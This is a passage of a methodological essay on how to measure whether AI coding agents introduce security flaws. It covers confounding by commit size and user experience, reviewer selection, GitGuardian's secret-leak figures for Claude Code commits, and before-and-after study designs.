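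Adjusting for commit size could easily reverse the comparison between agents and people. Suppose a person solves a task in 100 lines with a chance of a flaw per line of h = 0.0003, and an agent solves it in 200 lines with h = 0.0002. The total chance of a flaw is 3.0% for the person and 3.9% for the agent, so the agent's code is less secure. At 100 lines, the agent's chance would be only 2.0%, so a size-adjusted comparison would make the agent appear to improve security.

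Software researchers debated a similar question before AI coding agents existed. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, studied a large telecommunications system written in C++. Measures of how its classes (units of code) were structured seemed to predict which classes would fail, but none did after they controlled for class size. They concluded that future studies should always control for size. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented ..."*, objected that size is not a confounder here, because a confounder must causally precede the thing under study and a class's size does not precede its structure.

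Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) tested size as a mediator in 23 systems in *Does class size matter?* Size had a consistent role for only one of seven structural measures, and they advise researchers to examine their own data before deciding whether to control for size. That is sensible advice for judging how strongly size matters, but the data can't establish the direction of causation.

Evanco's objection is fairly strong when applied to agents. A developer usually decides to use an agent before anyone knows how many lines the commit will contain, so the scope of the task can influence that decision but the final line count cannot. Final size reflects both the scope and the agent's habits, so adjusting for it corrects some of the confounding but also removes some of the agent's effect. Scope and habits both seem to differ between agents and humans in real projects. Of the 790 Claude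 Code commits, 36% added features, compared with 17% in an earlier study of human commits, and the benchmarks show that agents also write more lines for an identical task.

A better adjustment would use information from before the work began, such as the type of task, the text of the issue and the part of the program it concerns. Mao and colleagues instead matched AI code to human code within 20% of its length where they could. This is a reasonable way to compare functions of similar length, but it can't detect any harm from AI tools writing longer functions.

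Since each denominator corresponds to a different estimand, studies should report three of them:

| Measure | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commits with a flaw | How likely is an agent-credited commit to need a security fix? | Depends on how people divide and squash their work |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines of comparable code | Is agent code less safe than human code of the same length and kind? | Ignores flaws in any extra code the agent writes |
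| Flaws per completed task | Does using an agent for a given task add flaws? | Repositories seldom record where a task starts and ends |

The share of commits with flaws can help a reviewer decide how closely to read, but it is a poor basis for a causal claim. When researchers measure flaws per line, they should compare code in the same language and from a similar part of the program. They should exclude generated files, and also tests unless the study concerns secrets. They should also publish the rate with and without the largest commits, since a single large commit can contain half the lines.

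Counting flaws per completed task comes closest to measuring the effect of using an agent on a fixed piece of work, because it includes the flaws in any extra code. In public data, the closest match to a task is probably a merged pull request linked to a single issue, plus any later commits needed to finish the job. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues come close to this by counting bugs per merged pull request, although two pull requests from the same project and month can still involve very different work.

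## Who uses agents, for what work, and how does that bias comparisons?

Suppose that coding agents have no effect on security. Novices' commits contain a flaw 4% of the time and experts' commits 1% of the time, with or without an agent. If novices make 60% of agent-credited commits and 20% of the others, the flaw rates are

agent-credited commits: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 1% = 2.8%

other commits: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6%

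The agent-credited commits contain flaws 1.75 times as often as other commits, although the agent made nobody's code worse. Splitting the commits by experience would show a ratio of 1 among both novices and experts, but a repository doesn't record which developers are novices.

Experience can bias a real comparison this way only if novices use agents for more of their work than experts do and also write less secure code. Some evidence supports both conditions, though neither gap looks as large as in the example.

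### Are the users less experienced?

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to GitHub commits up to the end of 2024. In this version, US developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 28%. The later version in *Science* (2026) covers 160,097 developers. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that version's figures as 37% for less experienced programmers and 27% for experienced ones.

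A gap of that size would cause much less bias than the one in the example. If novices and experts wrote equal amounts of code, novices would account for 58% of the AI-written code and 46% of the rest. With flaw rates of 4% for novices and 1% for experts, the ratio would be 1.14 instead of 1.75. The data end before agents became common, so they mostly describe people who used completion tools and chatbots.

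GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported that nearly 80% of developers new to the site used Copilot within their first week. GitHub gave no matching figure for established users, so this doesn't show that newcomers use Copilot more. The figure also includes people who tried Copilot only once, so it doesn't show how many let an agent write most of a project.

Both sources measure experience by time on GitHub, which is a poor measure of skill. An experienced programmer may have only just opened an account, and a student may have had one for years and hardly used it. *AIDev* (2026), which describes the AIDev dataset, lists whether newcomers or experienced developers adopt agents as an open question. The dataset records each user's followers and account creation date, but neither is a good measure of how well someone writes code.

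### Does experience make code more secure?

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, tested this with freelance developers. They assigned each developer to use no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version, and asked everyone to write the same small Python web application, which had to let users register, log in, and add or delete links. They told participants to pay attention to security, then checked the working programs for five kinds of flaw and gave one point for each kind a program avoided.

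| Group | Working programs | Mean security score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47 of 53 | 1.81 |
| Free Gemini | 41 of 53 | 2.07 |
| Paid Gemini | 50 of 53 | 2.26 |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant after adjusting for experience and other factors. The difference between the paid version and no AI came closest (p = 0.065). Gemini seemed to help most with passwords: 40% of the group without AI stored them insecurely, compared with 19% of those with Gemini. It hardly helped against cross-site request forgery, in which another website tricks a visitor's browser into sending a request. About 95% of the programs were open to this attack with or without Gemini.

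The researchers excluded 30 people for using the wrong tools and scored only programs that worked, so the groups in the table differ from those first assigned. This shrank the free group from 67 people to 41. If weaker programmers were more likely to be left out, the group's average score is too high.

Programming experience helped. An increase of one standard deviation, about five years, raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 43% according to the paper's text and by 23% according to its results table. Both figures are statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear even though its size is not. People who had trained or worked in security did no better than the others. They scored slightly lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

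Gemini's effect may also have depended on the user. People without security experience averaged 1.80 points without AI and 2.68 with the paid version, while those with security experience averaged 1.81 and 2.00. Each group had only 19 to 31 people, so the pattern may not replicate. If it does, two studies of the same tool could find different average effects just because their users differed in security experience.

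Participants in that experiment knew that security mattered. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues gave 14 professional engineers an agent, Gemini CLI, and a task that didn't mention security. None of the engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed a security problem. One of them saw that the profile page the agent wrote took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The two had entered the profession at different stages of AI adoption, and Bappy and colleagues concluded that years of experience are a limited guide to who uses AI securely. However, nobody in the study had more than five years of experience, so it couldn't compare novices with veterans.

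### New projects and delegated tasks

Projects that use agents also tend to be newer than those that don't. In Robbes and colleagues' sample from February 2026, 26.4% of the youngest tenth of projects had agent files or named them in .gitignore, compared with 8.0% of the oldest tenth. The difference is larger for projects started since agents became common. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that 71.8% of projects created after late August 2025 showed traces of an agent by April 2026, compared with 26.5% of older projects. Agents also do more of the work in new projects. Among new projects with agent files, 41% credited agents with more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the share among older projects.

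However, adoption is also higher in big projects. Among the older projects, 15.9% of the largest tenth by lines of code had agent files, compared with 6.9% of the smallest tenth. This may be partly because bigger teams have more people who might add such a file.

Comparing projects mixes the agent's effect with differences between kinds of software. A prototype may contain more flaws because nobody has reviewed it properly, but fewer published flaws because nobody has attacked it. New projects that use agents also use more Rust, TypeScript and Python, and less C and C++, than older ones. Rust's compiler prevents many of the memory errors that C allows, so agents could appear to write safer code because people use them for projects in safer languages.

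Within a project, developers choose which tasks to give to agents. Most of the engineers Bappy and colleagues interviewed said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. One would let it set up a new project "without any thought" but would not let it debug. If developers keep the risky work for themselves, agents can look safer than they are.

Suppose that 10% of an agent's commits touch security-sensitive code, compared with 40% of human commits, and that the agent is worse at both kinds of work:

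| | Flaws in sensitive work | Flaws in routine work | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 6% | 1.2% | 1.68% |
| Humans | 5% | 1% | 2.6% |

The agent leaves flaws 20% more often in each kind of work, yet its overall flaw rate is 35% lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Developers give agents some security work. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev for words such as "vulnerability" and "password", then read the matches. They judged 1,293 (3.85%) to be security-related. The share ranged from 1.3% for Codex to 14.6% for Claude Code, though the latter is only about 67 pull requests. Half of Copilot's security pull requests fixed vulnerabilities, while more than two thirds of Claude Code's added security features, such as login or encryption. A raw comparison of flaws in these two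 agents' security work would therefore reflect the difficulty of their different tasks as well as the quality of their work.

These figures don't show whether agents receive more or less security work than people, because Siddiq and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison. Their search also relied on pull request descriptions, so it would miss a pull request that adds an unsafe database query without mentioning security, which is the kind of change a security study needs to find.

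### What reviewers filter out

Reviewers merged 61.5% of the security-related pull requests that had been closed, and 77.3% of the others. The median security-related one stayed open for 3.92 hours and the median other one for 0.11 hours, or about seven minutes. Siddiq and colleagues read this as a sign that people examine agents' security work more carefully. Their figures for each agent suggest a much smaller difference:

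| Agent | Median hours, security-related | Median hours, other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 23.76 | 7.68 | 3.1 |
| Copilot | 18.32 | 12.87 | 1.4 |
| Claude Code | 5.13 | 1.71 | 3.0 |
| Cursor | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| Codex | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.5 |
| All agents | 3.92 | 0.11 | 36 |

The ratio is 36 for all agents together but no higher than 3.5 for any single agent. The combined ratio is so much higher because Codex opened about 65% of all pull requests in the dataset but only about 22% of the security-related ones, and people close Codex's pull requests within minutes. Most of the overall gap is a difference between agents, caused by the same kind of selection as in the novice example.

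Reviewers rejected 435 of the 1,130 closed security-related pull requests. The rejected ones were larger on average, changing 2,720 lines compared with 1,873 for the merged ones. Code in a main branch is therefore a selected part of what agents produced, and people also discard code before anyone opens a pull request. The AI code that Mao and colleagues compared with human code was also selected, because developers had already chosen to include it in their projects.

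Agents can submit flawed code more often than humans and still have a lower flaw rate among merged pull requests, if reviewers filter agent code more strictly. Suppose 10 of every 100 agent pull requests contain a flaw, compared with 5 of every 100 human ones. Reviewers reject 80% of the flawed agent pull requests but only 30% of the flawed human ones, and merge everything else. Flaws then remain in 2 of 92 merged agent pull requests (2.2%) and in 3.5 of 98.5 merged human ones (3.6%).

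Both results are correct. The first describes what the agent produces, and the second describes what users of the software receive after review. But a team can't use the second figure to predict what would happen if it stopped reviewing, or if agent pull requests arrived faster than reviewers could handle them. Some of Bappy and colleagues' participants already reviewed internal and experimental code less strictly than production code.

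### Matching similar work

The most direct remedy is to compare agent commits only with human commits that resemble them, for example in project, month, language, type of task and the author's experience. In the novice example, matching on true experience removes the whole bias. Matching works only if both groups contain enough similar commits. If a project's novices always use agents, the project has no unassisted novice commits to compare with theirs.

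Matching on a poor measure of experience removes much less of the bias. Suppose account age mislabels a quarter of novices' commits as expert and a quarter of experts' commits as novice. Among commits labelled "novice", the flaw rates would be 3.5% with an agent and 2.3% without, a ratio of 1.5, and the ratio among those labelled "expert" would be 1.6. A researcher could therefore report having controlled for experience when most of the false difference remained.

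Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, propose stricter matching of humans and language models in studies that don't use repository data. Researchers would give both groups identical tasks and instructions, pair models with people of comparable expertise, and check the security only of code that works. Earlier comparisons often didn't meet these standards. In one they describe, a single person wrote all the human code for 72 tasks, so the result depended heavily on that person's skill.

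Testing security only in programs that work keeps an empty program from counting as secure, but it also introduces another selection effect. If an AI tool helps people finish programs they would otherwise have abandoned, those programs count only in the AI group, and they may come from the weakest programmers.

### One developer, with and without an agent

Instead of trying to measure skill, researchers can compare each developer with themselves. A simple statistical model for this is

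flawsᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β × agentᵢₜ + errorᵢₜ

where i is a developer and t is a week. The term αᵢ, called a developer fixed effect, absorbs everything about that person that stays constant, such as long-standing habits and training. The term δₜ absorbs anything that affects everyone in the same week, such as a new scanner rule. What remains for β is the difference between the same developer's weeks with and without the agent. In the novice example, β would be zero.

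Only developers whose agent use varies contribute to the estimate of β. Someone who uses an agent every week has no weeks without one for comparison, so the result may not apply to the heaviest users. Hidden agent work is also a bigger problem here, because a known agent user's uncredited commits are more likely to involve an agent than a random developer's. This makes the two sides of the comparison more alike.

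Fixed effects also can't remove differences that change from week to week. The Simpson's paradox in the earlier table could occur within one person's work if that person delegated the page layout to an agent and wrote the login code by hand.

In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025, counting each person's completed pull requests and interactions with Copilot in code editors. They included fixed effects for engineers and weeks, and adjusted for the time each person spent in code editors and web browsers. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of low Copilot use than in weeks without it, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in weeks of high use.

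Busy or productive weeks could explain this pattern, because people may use Copilot more when they are getting more done anyway. Heilman and colleagues tested several versions of that explanation:

- If enthusiasm for AI in general were responsible, using Copilot in Word or Outlook should also predict more pull requests. It barely did.
- A team deadline should raise teammates' output as well, but an engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1 to 2% more pull requests from teammates.
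- If engineers had merely split their work into smaller pieces, the increase should be greatest for small pull requests. It was greatest for those that touched seven or more files, at 70% in high-use weeks.
- If they had switched from reviewing to writing code, they should have reviewed less in high-use weeks. They reviewed more.

The last result rules out a simple trade-off between writing and reviewing, but it could also reflect that engineers get more of everything done in some weeks than in others.

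β is the effect of Copilot only if no unmeasured factor that changes from week to week affects both Copilot use and output. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't verify this assumption, and say that easier tasks and bursts of motivation could still violate it. Daniotti and colleagues also used developer fixed effects to study output, and say their design was not optimised for causal effects.

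The Microsoft study measured output rather than security, and much of the Copilot use it counted was probably code completion. A security version would count the flaws in each engineer's work, but its assumption would be harder to defend. An easy task raises output somewhat, while whether a task involves passwords or payments may largely determine whether a vulnerability is possible. Researchers could reuse the teammate test by checking whether flaws in teammates' code also rose when one engineer used an agent more. If they did, a shared deadline would be a likelier cause than the agent.

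### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

When researchers can't measure a confounder, they can calculate how strong it would need to be to explain their result. This is a sensitivity analysis. For a confounder with two levels, such as novice and expert,

observed ratio = true ratio × (1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1))

Here k is how many times more often novices' commits contain flaws than experts' commits do, p₁ is the novices' share of agent commits, and p₀ is their share of the other commits. The formula assumes that the agent multiplies the flaw rate by the same amount for novices and experts. With k = 4, p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.2, the observed ratio is 1.75 when the true ratio is 1.

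Suppose a study reports a ratio of 1.75, and novices make 20% of the commits written without an agent. The table gives the share of agent commits that novices would have to make to produce that ratio if the agent itself had no effect.

| Flaw rate of novices relative to experts | Novices' share of agent commits needed |
|---|---|
| 2 times | Impossible |
| 3 times | 73% |
| 4 times | 60% |
| 8 times | 46% |

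The Gemini experiment suggests which row is realistic. If its odds applied to ordinary commits, where flaws are much rarer, a developer with about ten years less experience would leave flaws 1.5 to 2 times as often. In that case, experience alone could not explain a ratio of 1.75. But this is a rough extrapolation from one task, and several confounders can act together. For example, novices may also start more new projects and receive less review.

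Researchers should also consider confounders that favour the agent. In the example where developers kept sensitive work for themselves, that work was five times as likely as other work to contain a flaw (k = 5), and it made up 10% of the agent's commits and 40% of the humans'. The fraction in the formula is 1.4 / 2.6, or 0.54, so an observed ratio of 0.65 corresponds to a true ratio of 1.2.

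## Why did secret leaks in Claude Code commits double and then fall in 2025?

The best-known statistic about agents and security is that commits made with Claude Code leak secrets twice as often as other commits. It comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), and both commit size and the choice of users affect how to read it. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked credentials, so it profits when companies worry about leaks. It also scans new public commits on GitHub all year, so it can follow an agent month by month.

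### What GitGuardian found

GitGuardian scanned 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than in 2024. It counted a commit as Claude Code's if a co-author trailer contained an e-mail address known to belong to the agent, such as noreply@anthropic.com. It found 22 such commits in January and 2.16 million in December. Over the year, they made up 0.4% of the scanned commits and 0.9% of the leaks.

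| Period | Claude Code commits | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 3.2% leaked a secret | 1.5% of all public commits |
| August, the peak | 31 secrets per 1,000 commits | About 2.4 times the human-only rate |
| December | 13 secrets per 1,000 commits | Close to the human-only rate |

Some coverage overstated the findings. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) applied the Claude Code result to all AI coding assistants. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) treated the comparison as evidence of causation, stating that AI tools had "doubled the rate of secret leaks". GitGuardian warned on its blog against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers still decide what to accept and publish.

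### The yearly and monthly figures conflict

The 3.2% average equals 32 per 1,000, which is inconsistent with a worst month of 31 per 1,000, because an average can't be higher than its highest value.

The conflict between the two figures is worse if they measure different things, as GitGuardian's descriptions suggest. GitGuardian describes the yearly figure as the share of commits that contain a secret and the monthly one as the number of secrets per 1,000 commits. If 3.2% of commits contained at least one secret, there would be at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, and more if some commits contained several.

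The yearly figure of 3.2% for Claude Code is probably the number of secrets per 100 commits, not the share of commits that contain a secret. Across all commits, 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is 1.48 per 100, which matches the 1.5% that GitGuardian reports. Claude Code accounts for 0.9% of leaks and 0.4% of commits, which gives about 3.3 secrets per 100 commits, close to 3.2% given the rounding.

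The gap between the yearly and monthly figures is also larger than it looks. December supplied about 28% of the year's Claude Code commits, at 13 secrets per 1,000. Even if every other month had matched August's peak, the yearly average would have been about 26. The average would be roughly 20 if the number of commits grew steadily by 38% a month, the rate that gives December its 28% share, and the leak rate fell in equal steps from August to December.

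The yearly ratio compares Claude Code with all public commits, including its own, while the monthly ratio compares it with human-only commits. This difference affects the ratios, but it doesn't explain the conflict because it changes only the comparison group. Removing Claude Code's commits, 0.4% of the total, would lower the baseline only from 14.8 secrets per 1,000 to about 14.7. But the August figures imply a human-only rate of about 13 (31 ÷ 2.4).

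Both monthly rates are therefore lower than the yearly figures would suggest, so GitGuardian may have counted more strictly for the monthly series. According to its methodology, it excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates, and for detectors prone to false alarms it counts a secret only if the first occurrence passes a validity check. Either rule could have this effect, but GitGuardian doesn't say that it applied either one to only one series. If the monthly figures are better, the ratio for the whole year was closer to 1.6 than to 2.1.

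The monthly series shows the rise and fall, but its early months are weak evidence. GitGuardian describes a climb from "near zero" in January, when there were only 22 commits. At the human rate of 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, 22 commits would have about a 75% chance of containing no secrets, so a rate of zero in January doesn't show that Claude Code was safer then.

### Larger commits

From April onwards, Claude Code commits added about twice as many lines as human commits on average. If every added line is equally likely to contain a secret, commit size could account for most of the 2.4-fold gap in leak rates in August. But it doesn't explain why the leak rate kept rising between April and August, since the size gap already existed in April.

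Whether size explains the fall is harder to tell, because GitGuardian contradicts itself about the end of the year. It reports that the lengths of human and AI-assisted commits "evened out", but also that Claude Code commits "remain consistently larger". The two statements lead to different conclusions about leaks per line:

| Month | Secrets per commit, relative to humans | Lines per commit, relative to humans | Secrets per line, relative to humans |
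|---|---|---|---|
| August | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| December, if lengths evened out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| December, if Claude Code's were still twice as long | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If Claude Code and human commits became similar in length, shorter commits explain most of the fall and the leak rate per line hardly changed. If they didn't, Claude Code really improved, with its leak rate per line more than halving relative to the human rate. GitGuardian has the data to calculate secrets per line for each month, but published only the two series separately.

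GitGuardian attributes the shorter commits to better models. Users may also have started splitting their work into more commits, which would lower the leak rate per commit without preventing any leaks.

### New users and new kinds of work

Claude Code's users changed a great deal during 2025. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the agent became generally available on 22 May, joined the cheaper Pro subscription on 4 June and gained native Windows support on 11 July. Each step probably brought in less experienced users shortly before the July and August peak. GitGuardian (2026) also suggested in a press release that developers without formal training contributed to the leaks.

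A changing mix of users can change the average leak rate even if nobody's habits change. Suppose hobbyists leak 40 secrets per 1,000 commits and professional teams leak 10. If hobbyists made 70% of the commits in August and 10% in December, the overall rate would fall from 31 to 13 per 1,000.

That is a very large shift for four months. If Claude Code commits grew by 38% a month, December's total was about 3.6 times August's, so commits by hobbyists would have had to fall by almost half while the tool was spreading quickly. A changing mix of authors could explain part of the fall in leaks, but probably not all of it. GitGuardian could check this by following the same authors from August to December.

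The 3.2% is based only on commits that credit Claude, and the users who leave that credit in may also be less careful than others. In TFiR's *AI Code Is Leaking 29M Secrets*, Dwayne McDaniel, a developer advocate at GitGuardian, suggested that people who check Claude's work tend to make the commit themselves, while those who only run a quick test let Claude commit and sign it. GitGuardian published no data to test his suggestion.

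People were also building different things. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools, spread in 2025, and many of its setup guides told users to put keys directly in a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files, and these leaks peaked in August, the same month as leaks in Claude Code commits. But based on GitGuardian's yearly shares, Claude Code commits contained about 258,000 secrets, so the MCP leaks would be less than a tenth of that total even if they had all come from Claude Code users.

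### Scanners and blocked uploads

GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services. New detectors can raise the count without any change in behavior, but they apply to human commits too, so they would change the ratio between the two leak rates only if Claude Code's users leaked different kinds of keys than other developers. GitGuardian would also have counted many of these keys before, under a general category. It reran its improved false-alarm filter on data going back to 2021, so the filter change is unlikely to be the cause.

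GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads that contain recognisable keys, could have affected Claude Code commits more than other commits. Projects built with an agent may use newer AI services, and GitHub takes time to add the format of a new service's keys. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in 2025 and cites them as an example of this delay. If GitHub began to block such keys in the autumn, some leaks would never have reached the public record.

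Newly blocked keys could explain the whole fall, however, only if they accounted for 18 of the 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 58%. Only 55.4% of all the secrets GitGuardian found belonged to an identifiable service, and GitHub was already blocking many common types. Push protection therefore probably played a small part, unless the secrets in Claude Code commits were very different from the rest.

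### Was it Claude Sonnet 4.5?

GitGuardian says the fall "aligns with" the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and suggests that the model, or the workflow around it, had improved. But it also places the peak in July and August and describes a steady decline afterwards. Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until 29 September, so the model can't have caused the decline before then.

McDaniel credited the fall to a new "Opus" model, put the August peak at almost four times the baseline, and said the rate never returned to the human level. The written study contradicts him on all three points. Opus 4.1 came out on 5 August, at the peak, and Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, probably after most of the fall had happened.

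The changelog shows how easy it is to find a release near any change in the data:

| Date in 2025 | Change in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 22 May | General release, with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 |
| 5 August | Opus 4.1 |
| 14 August | Option to plan with Opus and do the rest with Sonnet |
| 29 September | Version 2.0, launched with Sonnet 4.5 |
| 15 October | Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
| 24 November | Opus 4.5, with new usage limits |

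From 22 May to the end of the year, every day was within 38 days of a new model's release, so almost any rise or fall in monthly data would appear to coincide with a release.

The software around the model changed as well. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the instructions Claude Code gave its model before and after version 2.0. The new instructions included a rule never to skip Git hooks, which are checks that can run automatically before a commit. Some teams use these hooks to scan for secrets, so this rule could have reduced leaks even if the model had stayed the same.

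Earlier updates could have increased leaks. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, extracted the instructions from old versions of Claude Code and compared version 1.0.0 (May) with version 1.0.67 (around the start of August). Between the two versions, Anthropic had removed a request to clean up files created for testing or debugging. A forgotten test script is a likely place for a working key, so the removal may have contributed to the summer rise, though nobody has checked.

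Sonnet 4.5 may have reduced leaks from October onwards, but the published data can't separate its effect from those of the new instructions, shorter commits or different users. The decline also seems to have begun without it.

### One credit, many models

The same problem affects any study that treats an agent as a single, unchanging product. Claude Code began to include the model's name in its co-author trailer only on 6 December 2025, so for most of the year that GitGuardian studied, the trailer didn't distinguish Opus commits from Sonnet commits. Even when the trailer includes a name, it may be wrong, because a bug put an incorrect name in the trailer for some models until Anthropic fixed it in *v2.1.174* in June 2026.

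Other agents have similar gaps. Robbes and colleagues note that Copilot users can choose between models from several companies and leave no trace of their choice in the repository, while Aider often records the model. They also warn that a company can change a model without announcing it, so even a correct name may not identify which version of the model wrote the code.

A single commit can also involve several models. When Haiku 4.5 arrived in Claude Code, Sonnet planned the work by default and Haiku carried it out. Later that month, Claude became able to choose models for its subagents, helpers that handle part of a task. If Sonnet decides to store a password in a file and Haiku writes the line, a commit trailer that names only one model can't show how each contributed.

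A yearly average combines all these versions and gives more weight to those with more commits. Suppose an old version made 1 million commits with 30 secrets per 1,000, and its replacement made 3 million with 14 per 1,000. The average is 18 per 1,000, which matches neither version's rate. If the replacement had arrived two months later, the average would have been higher, even though each version would have been just as safe.

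### How to study a release

Model releases can still be useful for research. Robbes and colleagues point out that a release has a clear date and that popular agents produce enough commits to compare the periods before and after it. Users don't choose the release date, so it is less likely than the decision to use an agent to depend on their skill or current task.

Comparing commits from before and after a model's release date includes everyone's work, whichever model they chose. Newer Claude Code trailers also make it possible to compare named models in the same week, but developers may save the strongest model for the hardest work. That model could then appear to leak more secrets because its tasks involve more passwords and outside services.

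A sound study would follow people who used the agent before and after the release, so that newcomers couldn't change the average. It would also need a control group, such as users of another agent that didn't change in those weeks. Suppose the leak rate fell from 25 to 15 per 1,000 commits among Claude Code users and from 20 to 17 in the control group. Whatever lowered the control group's rate, such as better push protection, probably affected the Claude Code users too. Subtracting the control group's fall of 3 from the Claude Code users' fall of 10 leaves a fall of 7 per 1,000 commits that the release might explain.

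The control agent must not use the new model. This rules out Copilot for many Anthropic releases, because it offers Anthropic's models too. Codex runs on OpenAI's models, but its commits are unsigned, so researchers would have to compare pull requests instead. Many Claude Code users commit without opening a pull request.

Not everyone switches to a new model at once. If 60% of commits after a release use the new model and the overall leak rate falls by 6 per 1,000, the rate among those commits fell by 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 per 1,000, assuming nothing changed for the other 40%. If the commit trailer doesn't name the model, researchers can't measure that share, so they can estimate only the effect of making the model available.

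Researchers should also repeat the analysis with false release dates. If leaks fell in equal steps from 31 in August to 13 in December, they fell by 4.5 each month, including between September and October, when Sonnet 4.5 became available. An imaginary release at the end of August would therefore appear to have had the same effect as the real one, so the October fall alone would not be evidence that Sonnet 4.5 helped.

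The rules for crediting an agent in commits have to stay the same throughout the study. VS Code 1.117 turned on Copilot's co-author trailer by default on 22 April 2026, according to dmitrivMS in *VS Code changes default for Copilot co-author attribution in commit messages*. Commits with the trailer had previously come from people who chose to add it, but after the change they came from almost everyone. A study of a model released that week would therefore compare different groups of users before and after the release, even if it included every credited commit.

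Robbes and colleagues warn that costs and usage limits affect who uses an agent and for what. Anthropic changed Claude Code's usage limits on the day it added Opus 4.5, and opened the model to Pro subscribers nine days later. Any change in leaks during those weeks could come from the model or from people using it more.

Secrets suit this kind of study because a scanner can find them as soon as a commit appears. Researchers would need about 54,000 commits from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15 to 13 leaking commits per 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if leaks cluster among a few users, but Claude Code had 2.16 million commits in December 2025 alone. Published vulnerabilities are much less suitable because people may take years to find a flaw, and by then the agent will have used many more models.

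### How quickly the results age

GitGuardian published its study on 17 March 2026. The headline finding was that Claude Code commits leaked twice as many secrets as human commits, but there was almost no difference in the latest month studied. Claude Code had offered Opus 4.5 for only the last five weeks of the study period, and the model had been available for almost four months when the study was published.

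Academic studies usually take longer. If a team had collected commits when Claude Code became generally available in May 2025 and published six months later, Anthropic would have added three newer models by then. By 9 November 2026, Anthropic was moving Claude Code users from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026). It immediately switched Pro and Max subscribers who had chosen the older model, while those on Team and Enterprise plans had to wait for their organisation's permission. For a time, Claude Code therefore ran different models for different customers, and a public commit doesn't show which plan its author had.

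Robbes and colleagues recommend repeating studies regularly, because data on agents go out of date faster than most software data. For secrets, much of this repetition could be automated. A company that already scans every public commit could publish monthly leak rates for each named model, per commit and per line, and keep the earlier figures for comparison. Studies that rely on people to check flaws by hand are harder to repeat often, so they should report the dates of the commits and, where the trailers allow it, the names of the models.

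## Can comparing projects before and after adoption isolate the agent's effect?

Researchers can compare whole projects before and after they adopt an agent, instead of comparing agent commits with human ones. They then need to know when a project started using the agent, but not which commits the agent wrote. A monthly count of the flaws in the whole codebase reflects repairs as well as new flaws. Features of a project that don't change, such as its purpose or main language, can't explain a change over time.

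### Subtracting the change in other projects

Suppose that projects adopting an agent go from an average of 10 new scanner warnings a month to 16. Over the same period, similar projects that don't adopt one go from 8 to 11. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

(16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3

As in the model release example, subtracting the change in non-adopters from the change in adopters removes whatever affected both groups equally. The adopters can start from a higher level, because the comparison uses only the changes.

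The agent's effect is three warnings only if the adopters would also have gained three without it, going from 10 to 13. This is the parallel trends assumption. If the adopters were about to build something complicated and would have gained five warnings anyway, the agent added only one. Nobody can observe what they would have gained, so no test can prove the assumption.

The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in numbers of warnings or in percentages. If the adopters' warnings would have risen by 37.5% without the agent, as the comparison group's did, they would have reached 13.75. The agent's effect would then be 2.25 warnings (16%) instead of the 3 (23%) found by assuming equal changes in number. Studies of agents usually analyse logarithms, so they assume equal percentage changes.

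### Checking the assumption

Researchers can make parallel trends more plausible by choosing comparison projects that resemble the adopters. They often use a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a project with a given age, size and recent activity would adopt an agent that month. They then match each adopter to non-adopters with similar scores. Matching balances only the characteristics they measured.

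An event-study plot shows the gap between the two groups in each month before and after adoption. In the example, the gap should stay near 2 before adoption and then rise to 5. If it was already rising before adoption, the adopters were probably already on a different trend. A flat line before adoption is reassuring, but it can't show that the groups would have stayed parallel afterwards without the agent, and noisy data can hide a slope.

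Researchers can also check the comparison with false dates, as with model releases. They give each project an earlier adoption date and use only data from the months before real adoption. If the comparison is sound, they should find no effect.

### When projects adopt at different times

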